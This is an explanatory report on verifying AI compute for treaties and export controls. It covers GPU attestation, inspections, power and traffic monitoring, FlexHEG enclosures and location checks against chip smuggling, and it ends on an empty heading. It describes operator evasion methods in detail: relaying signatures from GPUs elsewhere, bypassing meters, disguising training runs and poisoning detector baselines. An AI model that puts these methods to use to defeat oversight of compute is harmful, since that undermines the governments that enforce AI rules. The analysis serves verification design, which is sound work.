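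The boot code that takes the first measurement has to be correct and unchangeable. A flaw in it may allow altered firmware to report the approved hash. The manufacturer can't repair boot code in read-only memory, so the owner may have to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the example cluster's 1,024 GPUs would cost about $31 million.

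To test this assumption, the verifier can study the code if the designer discloses it, check that sample chips contain the same code, and pay outside experts to attack it. Security academics told Baker and colleagues (2025) that hardware companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attempt such attacks. NVIDIA also had no bug bounty at the time, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws.

Each chip also needs a secret key that no other chip shares and nobody has copied. An operator with a copy of the key could sell the GPU and keep answering attestation requests as if it were still installed. A correct signature shows that the signer has the key, but not that nobody else does. The verifier therefore has to watch how the manufacturer creates the keys, or have the chip generate a new one during an inspection. Trying to extract keys from sample chips would show roughly how much it costs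 to copy one.

### Everything else that touches the evidence

Attestation has to cover every component that could alter the evidence. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which only some chips follow the rules, or in which a malicious processor sends unrecorded instructions to a compliant AI chip. In either case, the compliant chips' reports would show no violations. One remedy is for each chip to require a certificate from the others before exchanging data with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests using encrypted links between components to verify which chips an operator has connected.

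Where the root of trust sits also matters. Google (2024) describes the security hardware in its own data centres, which is designed on the assumption that everything outside a chip's package, including circuit boards and cables, is untrustworthy. It warns that an attacker can get around a separate root-of-trust chip by tampering with the slow connection between that chip and the component it protects. NVIDIA's switch trays use such separate chips. Google also puts a root of trust inside the package, but it designed the system to protect an honest operator from intruders and rogue employees.

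A verifier can check which components the attestation covers by altering one at a time and seeing whether the evidence changes. The example cluster has at least 2,304 devices with their own firmware, but the verifier needs to test only one or two of each model.

The verifier also has to trust whoever approves the reference values and signs the updates. A dishonest manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key, could approve altered firmware. If the source code is public, the verifier can build the firmware itself and compare the hashes. Otherwise, it has to inspect the code under a confidential arrangement or trust the manufacturer.

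### Between one check and the next

A nonce shows that a chip answered just now, but the operator could load approved firmware for the check and different firmware afterwards. With Fleet Intelligence's default daily check, an operator who knows the schedule has most of a day to do this. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that the required firmware was there all along:

- An update could remove the option to turn off secure boot. Hardware makers have tried this before, but their versions had exploitable flaws.
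- A counter in the chip could go up on every clock cycle that the chip runs without approved firmware. It has to be large enough not to start again from zero. At 2 GHz, a 32-bit counter would do so after about 2 seconds, and a 64-bit counter after about 290 years.
- The verifier could send a password when the chip starts and ask for it later. The firmware keeps the password in memory that loses its contents without power, so a missing password reveals an interruption.
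- The verifier could send queries at random times, with a deadline too short for the operator to reload the approved firmware.

Random queries are the only one of these that might work on existing chips without new firmware or hardware. Suppose each GPU is queried once a day on average, at random and independently of the others. An operator who runs unapproved firmware on one GPU for an hour has a 96% chance of avoiding a query (e^(−1/24)). For 500 GPUs, the chance of avoiding every query in that hour is less than one in a billion (e^(−500/24)). Random checks are therefore much better at catching a large training run than a small job on one chip. They don't help if the altered code leaves the measurements unchanged, and Baker and colleagues note that they may conflict with a rule that isolates the cluster from outside networks.

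For workload claims, the verifier also needs to know that no records are missing. An operator could hand over accurate signed records of every permitted job and delete the record of a forbidden one. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip keep a secure count of the records it has signed, so that a verifier who receives 49 records when the count is 50 can tell that one is missing.

### Place, tampering and hidden hardware

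The verifier has to know which server and which site each signature came from. Otherwise the operator can relay a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere, as in TEE.fail. Some new designs leave this problem out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting to properties of large generative models, assumes the H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes interposers on the memory connections and physically swapped GPUs from its threat model. An inspector could test the link by disconnecting a server from every network, sending it a nonce over a cable and checking that the expected eight GPUs still answer. This would show where those GPUs were on the day of the inspection.

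The hardware also needs to resist physical tampering or at least show traces of it. Tamper-proof hardware is much harder to build than tamper-evident hardware, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that tamper evidence is the right standard. It takes as its model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank CNAS, also considers tamper evidence potentially sufficient where inspectors can visit occasionally. Skilled attackers can test tamper evidence by trying to open sample devices without leaving a trace.

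Finally, the operator's declaration must include all the relevant hardware. Attestation can't test this, so the verifier has to compare the declared chips with factory and sales records. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories able to make advanced chips in 2023, which would make a register of new chips fairly practical. Chips that companies had already sold would be harder to account for.

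### After a break

Researchers will probably keep finding flaws, so the verifier needs a way to withdraw trust from a broken key or firmware version and restore it later. Without one, an attacker with one stolen key could keep producing valid evidence for years. Scher and Thiergart say that protection against reinstalling old firmware is critical if governments want to change firmware-based rules over time.

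Google's root-of-trust chips reject code that the company has revoked, and its latest circuit boards can rebuild a whole machine from one working chip. But Google wants its machines to recover, while an operator under inspection may prefer to keep running flawed firmware. CNAS proposes a security module that would stop an AI chip from working until its owner installed the current firmware.

A verifier can test revocation by declaring one GPU's key compromised as a drill and measuring how long the attestation services keep accepting it. The verifier also needs a plan for a flaw that affects a whole product generation, because revoking every affected key would leave it without signed evidence for all 1,024 GPUs on the same day.

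### Which claims need which assumptions?

In the table, "partly" means that the claim needs only some of the assumption, or needs it only in some cases.

| Assumption | Identity | Configuration | Location | Workload | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unchangeable boot code | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Secret, unique device keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Coverage of every component that can alter the evidence | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
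| Trustworthy reference values and update signers | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fresh and continuous evidence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Binding of chip to host and place | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection against physical tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Complete declaration of hardware | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Revocation and recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

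A GPU's identity is the least demanding claim to verify. A GPU with altered firmware is still the same GPU, so the verifier needs sound boot code and firmware only to the extent that they protect the key that identifies it. Verifying that there are no undeclared chips depends mainly on a complete record of hardware, and attestation helps only by confirming which chips on that record are accounted for.

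If a verifier ignores the assumptions marked "partly" and gives each one marked "yes" an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all the "yes" assumptions hold is 86% for identity, 77% for location and 66% for workload. These figures are rough because one successful attack can break several assumptions at once.

If the example cluster has Blackwell GPUs and the operator runs Fleet Intelligence, the identity claim is fairly well supported. Unless someone has extracted keys, valid answers signed with 1,024 different keys show that the operator has access to 1,024 genuine chips.

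The configuration claim fails because only the GPUs send signed evidence, so the operator could hide a fast link between two groups of 128 GPUs that should be separate. The location claim fails because the signed evidence doesn't tie the GPU to a place. An inspector could fix this for a while by testing each of the 128 servers over a cable.

The workload claim has the most gaps. The service provides no signed record of jobs, the daily checks are too far apart, and the operator can open any server. The absence claim depends on sales records and searches. Fleet Intelligence doesn't support even the identity claim for H100s, so the verifier would have to use other NVIDIA software to collect the GPUs' signed reports.

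### When the verifier doesn't trust the chip's designer

So far, the verifier could rely on NVIDIA for the boot code, device keys, reference values and revocation. But a Chinese inspector checking an American data centre may suspect that NVIDIA is helping the operator. The inspector would then need someone other than NVIDIA to support each of those assumptions.

The designer could keep a copy of every device key, or sign altered firmware when its government asks. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to revoke the designer's signing key and let a chosen verifier approve firmware instead. But the verifier might then sabotage the operator's chips, so both sides would probably want every update to carry both signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows a similar arrangement, in which a group of states must approve the rules a chip enforces. Revocation also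 depends on the designer's hardware, which could contain a second, hidden key that revocation wouldn't disable.

To look for hidden keys and other backdoors, the verifier has to check that the chip matches its published design and that the design itself is sound. The first check means taking sample chips apart and photographing each layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies of the chip at once or scanning only the security components.

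Even good images of a chip can mislead. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared electron-microscope images of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip. The images came from four chips, made with processes from 90 down to 28 nanometres. In every process, they found pairs of cells with different functions that looked the same, or nearly the same, from the back of the chip. Often the two cells in a pair gave opposite outputs. By swapping such cells, they created a backdoor in Ibex, an open processor design, that could give a program privileges it shouldn't have.

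The smallest process was clearly the most susceptible, and AI chips use much smaller ones. Dorschel and colleagues recommend leaving the look-alike cells out of sensitive designs, which they expect to have little effect on chip area or speed. An inspector could require this. But the researchers assumed an honest designer and an attacker who could only swap standard cells, and they say that no practical defence exists against an attacker who can make any change.

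A perfect scan also wouldn't reveal a weakness in the published design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend that rival states review a design together and require a justification for each design choice. They expect such a review to work better for firmware and chip logic than for physical defences, which are harder to verify mathematically.

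Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier and the operator produce the reference values together by confidentially emulating a compliant start-up. The emulation can't run on the suspect chips, because a confidential system is secure only on hardware that the verifier already has reason to trust. It could run on a small cluster that both sides guard, where the verifier would supply and secure the chips and the operator would control what information leaves the cluster.

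The designer might also understate a chip's performance. If a GPU could do twice as many operations as specified, a verifier who added up the declared work would miss half its capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known ones, or counting its operations per clock cycle from a scan and measuring the clock speed separately.

### Two suppliers who don't trust each other

Aarne and Petrie consider how rival blocs could trust a "guarantee processor", a security chip that sits beside the AI chip and produces verifiable claims about what it does. The blocs could review an existing design or create a new one together. If they can't cooperate that closely, each could make its own version, and every message would pass through both. The device would lock if the two gave different outputs.

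A backdoor in one bloc's processor would then be of little use, because the other processor wouldn't have it. Both sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc. They say an increase in overhead from 5% to 10%, for example, wouldn't be prohibitive.

Each bloc could instead make the enclosures for the other's AI chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie don't think this would work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc making it could deliberately add a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

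An agreed design also doesn't guarantee that the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in 1,000 finished devices in detail. If a factory had altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If it had altered only 100, the chance would be about 10%, so they also recommend sending devices to customers at random. If a million devices included 1,000 altered ones, an operator buying 1,024 would get about one of them on average.

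### Are existing chips good enough?

CNAS says that AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already sell chips with many of the necessary features, and suggests starting with firmware updates for exported AI chips in places with a high risk of diversion. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, makes the narrower claim that a software update alone could locate a chip to within about 50 miles. A signal takes roughly 0.8 ms to travel that distance and back through optical fibre. Accuracy to within 50 miles is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building.

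Baker and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect current on-chip mechanisms to have unfixable design flaws unless governments and companies make a major effort, which could include replacing millions of chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes firmware-based controls as quick to introduce but vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure. It proposes building future chips with thousands of small security blocks, each of which would check that the chip had permission to run.

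Purpose-built hardware can have weaknesses too. Ansari estimates that 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100-sized chip, but objects that they would be exposed across its surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. CNAS says that commercial security features aren't typically designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing mechanisms may be secure enough. **They mainly disagree about how far updates can improve chips that companies have already sold.** For treaties, this question supports the sceptics, because an update can fix flawed firmware but can't repair permanent boot code, add a physical seal or, on current Intel processors, change how the chip encrypts memory.

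CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate security for new chips, and Ansari cites an estimate of another 4 years for the chips to become widespread. If work began in 2027, governments could rely on the chips at scale between 2032 and 2035.

Whether a verifier can use existing chips in the meantime depends on what the operator would gain by cheating. A company that sells 200 H100s at $30,000 each makes $6 million. If getting caught means losing that money and paying a $60 million fine, selling is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds about 9%. An export-control agency can therefore make some use of evidence that a skilled attacker could sometimes fake. The same reasoning is less reliable for a treaty, because a state may value a hidden training run far more than it fears any penalty.

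| Who might deceive the verifier | Claim at stake | Are existing features enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant who controls only software | Workload | Probably, if the operator is honest |
| Company that might resell its chips | Identity and country | Probably, with current firmware and surprise inspections |
| Company that might hide a training run | Configuration and workload | No, because too many components go unchecked and the company can open its servers |
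| State that controls the operator and the chip designer | Workload and absence | No, the verifier needs jointly inspected hardware and evidence from outside the chips |

Ansari finds the same pattern across 20 proposed mechanisms, where those that treaties need most, such as computation meters built into the chip, are the least developed. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest placing separate monitoring devices around the AI chips. Rival states could agree on a simple sensor's design and inspect it much more easily than they could an H100. Some of these devices would also work with chips that operators already own.

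## What can be checked from outside the computers?

A meter on the power cable, a tap on the network cable and an inspector who counts GPUs produce evidence that never passes through the prover's firmware. But the verifier has to get into the building, install the equipment and make sure the operator doesn't tamper with it.

### Counting, sampling and sealing

Scher and Thiergart say that governments could begin physical inspections immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that the chips don't leave. Two inspectors working separately, at five minutes per server, could open all 128 servers in the example cluster in less than six hours. The political difficulty is greater, because governments may find on-site inspections intrusive and worry about privacy and sovereignty (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification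 methods for international AI agreements*).

Inspectors with less time can open an unannounced random sample of servers, as they could with drives. If the operator has emptied 10 of the 128 servers, a random sample of 30 has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them.

Counting the GPUs supports the identity and location claims, but a heat sink covers each chip, so the inspectors see only a board and its label. The operator could have fitted broken or cheaper boards. Having each GPU sign a nonce over a cable, or testing its capacity, would help expose this. An operator with two sites could also show the same 200 GPUs at both, unless inspectors visit the sites at the same time or mark the boards they count.

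Between visits, the verifier depends on seals and cameras. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest adapting those that nuclear inspectors use. They note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but doubt that an operator could tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators unnoticed.

Suppose that opening a sealed server has a 5% chance of leaving a trace that inspectors will spot. The operator then has a 60% chance of opening 10 servers unnoticed, but only about a 0.1% chance of opening all 128. These figures assume that the openings are independent, but an operator who finds a method that never leaves a trace can use it on every server.

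Inspectors can count only what is in the rooms they enter. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A hidden copy of the example cluster would need only about 1 MW. Sales records are also incomplete. The paper cites the research institute Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The paper estimates that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, and 100,000 chips would fill about 98 clusters like the example.

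### How much can a power meter miss?

Undeclared GPUs need electricity, so a meter on the building's supply can provide some evidence for the absence claim. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure works out to about 1 kW per H100, so at full load the example cluster should draw about 1,024 kW, and each undeclared H100 would add about 1 kW. If the reading or the expected load is uncertain, undeclared GPUs could go undetected. The table shows four assumed cases.

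| Source of uncertainty | Power it could hide | Undeclared H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Meter accurate to 1% | 10 kW | 10 |
| Meter accurate to 5% | 51 kW | 51 |
| Cooling and other overheads uncertain by 10% of the total | 102 kW | 102 |
| Declared GPUs secretly run at 70% of their expected power | 307 kW | 307 |

A better meter fixes only the first two. Separate meters on the cooling system and on each rack would help with the others, unless the operator put the undeclared GPUs in the same racks as the declared ones. The operator could also power the undeclared GPUs from a supply that bypasses the meter. Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data centre inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring. Inspectors therefore have to trace the cables as well as read the meter.

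An operator can run undeclared work on declared GPUs, so it may not need extra ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates how much of this work could go undetected by a perfect power meter. On an A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on which numbers the chip multiplied. A hidden operation on 8-bit numbers could take as little as 0.51 picojoules. The operator can do the declared work at the low end of its energy range and use the energy saved for undeclared work.

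Let h be the share of the GPU's 16-bit capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, can't exceed either of these limits:

- Energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26
- Time: 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when idle. The 2 is there because the A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The worst case for the verifier is when h is 0.42 and both limits are about 1.16. The number of hidden operations the meter can't rule out is then larger than the number the GPU could have done at 16 bits in the whole period.

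This worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the operator at once, which may be impossible in practice. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 0.41, equivalent to the full output of about 420 GPUs in the example cluster. If the verifier can re-run the declared work at an observed operating point and impose the paper's other restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059, or about 60 GPUs. The measurements come from A100s, so the figures for H100s may differ.

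### The rhythm of a training run

Second-to-second changes in power use can show what kind of work the GPUs are doing. When many GPUs train one model together, they typically compute and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts and needs only two power readings a second. In simulations, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate.

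They then tried eight ways to disguise training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. In its strongest form, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, the example cluster's 1,024 GPUs would do the useful work of about 280 to 530.

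These results support a workload claim, but they come from a model of a data centre. The main job in that model accounted for 90% of the computing load's peak power, so the results don't show that the detector would find a small training run in a cluster that mostly answers users' queries. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector.

A sensor on each GPU gives more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of permitted work and flagged anything that did not match. It detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

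An operator who can't touch the probe could instead corrupt the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 five-second recordings, about 28 minutes in total. Adding 18 recordings of training, or a minute and a half, was enough to hide one of the test runs completely. The monitor raised no alarms on permitted work and still flagged training that ran openly, so even a test with known training would not have exposed the problem. **To make reliable recordings, the verifier has to know what the GPU is running, which is what the probe was supposed to establish.**

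### Fingerprinting the cluster's traffic

An operator who hides a job usually wants to get the results out of the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every network link between a cluster and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The prover's and verifier's devices generate shared random numbers in advance.
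2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, using the random numbers where it needs unpredictable values. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.
3. A processor hashes the contents of each group of packets.
4. The verifier receives and timestamps the hashes, while the prover stores the full data.

The hashes commit the prover to a record of the traffic without revealing it.

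Each side can check what the other's processors do, so neither has to trust them. The gateway uses optical splitters, passive components that send part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre. One splitter gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the prover can confirm that only hashes leave. The verifier's hash processor might still send secrets by varying the timing of the hashes, so the hashes pass through a timing device that the prover controls. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed the hashes.

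The random numbers also come from both sides. The prover and the verifier each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can steer the result. The combined number has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 elsewhere. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

A dishonest verifier could still try to guess the traffic from its hashes. If a hash covered only one token (a word or part of a word) of a chatbot's reply, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend sending about 10 tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

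The storage cost is modest. If every token travels in its own packet, which is very inefficient, the operator of 100,000 GPUs would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, costing roughly €22.5 million. The example cluster's share would be about 12.9 petabytes and €230,000.

Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in Python but have not built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while the example cluster could produce about 3.3 gigabits per second under the same assumptions, roughly 84 times as much. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration, and say security specialists should then try to break it.

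The gateway also can't stop a hidden job from running or inspect data that leaves by another route, such as radio signals, the power lines, or a 30 TB drive that a technician carries out.

### Recomputing a sample of the work

The hashes become evidence about the workload when the verifier asks the prover to explain them. Suppose each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If the first reply has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second.

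When the verifier challenges that hash, the prover sends both prompts and the recorded replies to a separate verification facility. The facility runs the declared model again, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. A match is good evidence that the declared work produced this traffic. With 3,200 random challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreported 0.1% of its records.

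A hidden training run wouldn't cause any of these checks to fail. To detect it, the verifier has to add up the GPU-hours the declared work needed. The example cluster provides 24,576 GPU-hours a day, so if the declared work accounts for 22,000, the operator could have used the other 2,576 for something else. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". It depends on an accurate count of the GPUs and on knowing how quickly they can do the declared work.

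The facility must also keep the operator's models secret. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting similar network taps around the facility to control what leaves it. The verifier could then repeat the work on the same type of GPU without trusting the GPU.

Repeating a calculation exactly is difficult because GPUs can round numbers differently from one run to the next. If the facility accepts small differences, the operator can use them to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a 1 TB model this way in less than three days. The example cluster would need about 15 months to leak the same model, but it could leak a 1 GB file in about 11 hours. Detailed records of the software and settings could make exact repetition possible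 and largely close this channel.

### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

The guarantee processor that rival blocs might review or build together is part of a design called FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a secure enclosure containing the AI chip and this processor, which sits between the chip and everything outside the enclosure. The processor can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and can sign a statement that the work followed an agreed rule without revealing the work.

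A group of guarantee processors could count the operations that went into training a model. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each processor kept only a running total, A's processor would add B's 3,000, which already includes A's operations, to its own 2,000 and wrongly report 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each processor keep a separate count for every chip, which gives the correct 3,000. The records for a million chips would take only about 30 MB.

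If the guarantee processor gets the count for each chip from the GPU's own counters, altered firmware could falsify the count. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor could check what the GPU reports by recomputing random parts of its results.

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past work, but an operator who no longer cares about being caught could open it and ignore the rules. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the chip when its sensors detect a break-in, for example by measuring a fine mesh of wires in its walls. It probably needs a battery to keep the sensors working if someone disconnects the power.

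Manufacturers could build FlexHEG into new chips, or another company could add it to existing ones.

| | Integrated version | Retrofitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the guarantee processor | On the AI chip or its circuit board | In a replacement network card or an expansion slot |
| Help needed from the chip maker | Substantial | Less |
| Works with existing chips | No | Yes |
| Time needed | 3.7–7.9 years before it displaces older chips in frontier AI | Less than 2 years to design and test one version, according to Scher and Thiergart |
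| Main security concern | Harder for outsiders to audit if deeply integrated | Easier to separate from the AI chip |

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that the integrated version would not be ready by then. They guess that operators would tolerate a cost increase of about 5% if they needed FlexHEG to comply with regulations, or about $1,500 for each $30,000 GPU in the example cluster.

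Maintenance could be a bigger problem. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but a single fault may mean opening an enclosure that holds many chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate, from Meta's experience training a model on H100s, that an unexpected hardware failure occurs about once every 50,000 GPU-hours. The example cluster would have one about every two days. If each repair meant opening a sealed server, inspectors would have to supervise the repair and replace the seals each time. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that a sealed unit can keep working after a few failures.

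Cooling also makes the enclosure harder to seal. A B200, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that removes it has to pass through the enclosure or exchange heat at its wall.

Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into even the best current enclosures, although they can't estimate the cost per device. That ability matters more if the state can extract one key and reuse it than if it has to open thousands of enclosures without leaving a trace.

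### What does the verifier still have to trust?

Outside evidence reduces the verifier's dependence on the prover's firmware, but creates new things to trust.

| Evidence | Claims it mainly supports | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and seals | Identity and location | Inspectors, seals and cameras |
| Total power | Absence | The meter, the cable plan and the estimate of the honest load |
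| Power patterns | Workload | The sensor and the recordings of permitted work |
| Traffic hashes and recomputation | Workload | Its own hash processor, the building's isolation and the verification facility |
| FlexHEG | Configuration and workload | The guarantee processor's design and manufacture, and the enclosure |

Combining several kinds of evidence helps most when they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose a count, a power meter and a traffic check each miss a violation 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is a 5% chance that the operator has bribed the person who looks after all three, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 5%. Having a separate team look after each one, preferably from different countries, would reduce this risk.

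When the verifier can't get enough evidence about what a cluster is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching off the hardware and continuously checking that it stays off. This is much easier to check with a power meter. Idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, so the total draw of 1,024 idle A100s could vary by about 34 kW, enough to hide 34 busy H100s. GPUs that are switched off should draw almost nothing, and even one H100 at full load would add about 1 kW.

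## How far do current chip-tracking rules depend on software reports?

Checking compliance with US export rules is a narrower task than verifying an AI treaty would be, because it means establishing whether each chip is still in the country and with the company that the government approved. At present, these checks depend heavily on what sellers know. According to guidance cited by the Senate Banking Committee from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the rules, several requirements depend on a person's knowledge of who will use a product and where it will end up.

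In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he said he believed smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

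### How far away can the chip be?

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a verifier's server sends a chip a nonce and receives a signed reply 10 ms later. The signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so whatever signed the reply is within 1,000 km of the server:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

The operator can add delay but can't remove it, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the signer is nearby. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the signer is far away, because indirect cable routes and network congestion also add delay.

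The true limit is somewhat looser. Radio and laser links through the air carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so an operator with such a link could reply within 10 ms from up to 1,500 km away. Signing also takes time, and each millisecond of it adds 100 km to the calculated distance. If the verifier subtracts the usual signing time, an operator who signs faster than usual can answer from further away.

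Whether this is precise enough depends on where the chip is supposed to be. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a signed reply that reaches a Singapore server within 10 ms can't have come from mainland China. Hanoi is only about 130 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need the reply within about 1.3 ms to rule out China. Using several "landmark" servers narrows the area, because the signer has to be within range of all of them. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

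**The test locates the key, which may not be in the chip.** If someone extracts the key, a cheap computer in Malaysia can use it to answer every request on time while the GPU runs in China.

An operator could also leave the key in the GPU and relay the request. A computer in Kuala Lumpur might forward the nonce to a GPU in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. This fails if the GPU has to sign before the deadline, because the detour adds at least 25 ms over fibre. The relay works if the verifier times the reply from a monitoring program and collects the GPU's signature separately, without a deadline. The verifier then has an accurate location for the program and a genuine signature from a GPU somewhere else.

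Altered firmware is less of a problem here than for a self-report, because the limit on distance still holds as long as the firmware can't copy the key out of the chip.

### What has NVIDIA required?

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, which it said lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. The customer whose chips are being audited therefore helps to produce the evidence. NVIDIA also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products were where they were allowed to be.

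NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the Epoch AI count cited earlier, although that count may include other companies' chips. NVIDIA's figure doesn't show how many of the GPUs are outside the United States or how many can sign evidence.

TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that NVIDIA had disclosed neither its enforcement procedures nor any penalties. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the company also gave no start date and didn't explain how audits would establish location. Of these missing details, the method for establishing location matters most, because a location label chosen by the operator would be only a self-report.

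TRT World reported that the location software NVIDIA described in December 2025 would use signal delays and the GPU's confidential-computing features. This combination could become a sound test if the GPU itself signs the reply that NVIDIA times. Otherwise, the operator can relay the signature from a GPU elsewhere.

The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so it can't do much about a Malaysian shell company that buys servers from a reseller and may have no contract with NVIDIA. Huang told senators that the smuggled chips came "from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

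Site visits work only if the customer lets inspectors in. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA chips, is under US criminal investigation over suspected smuggling. NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said that NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, but that NVIDIA had found no proof of smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. Refusing further sales gives customers a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show where the chips already sold have gone.

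Even a correct location doesn't show who is using a chip. The US remote-access rule that took effect in November restricts which companies may rent large clusters abroad. To enforce it, BIS needs to know who the tenants are and who owns them, and a GPU's signature can't provide either.

### What would the Chip Security Act accept?

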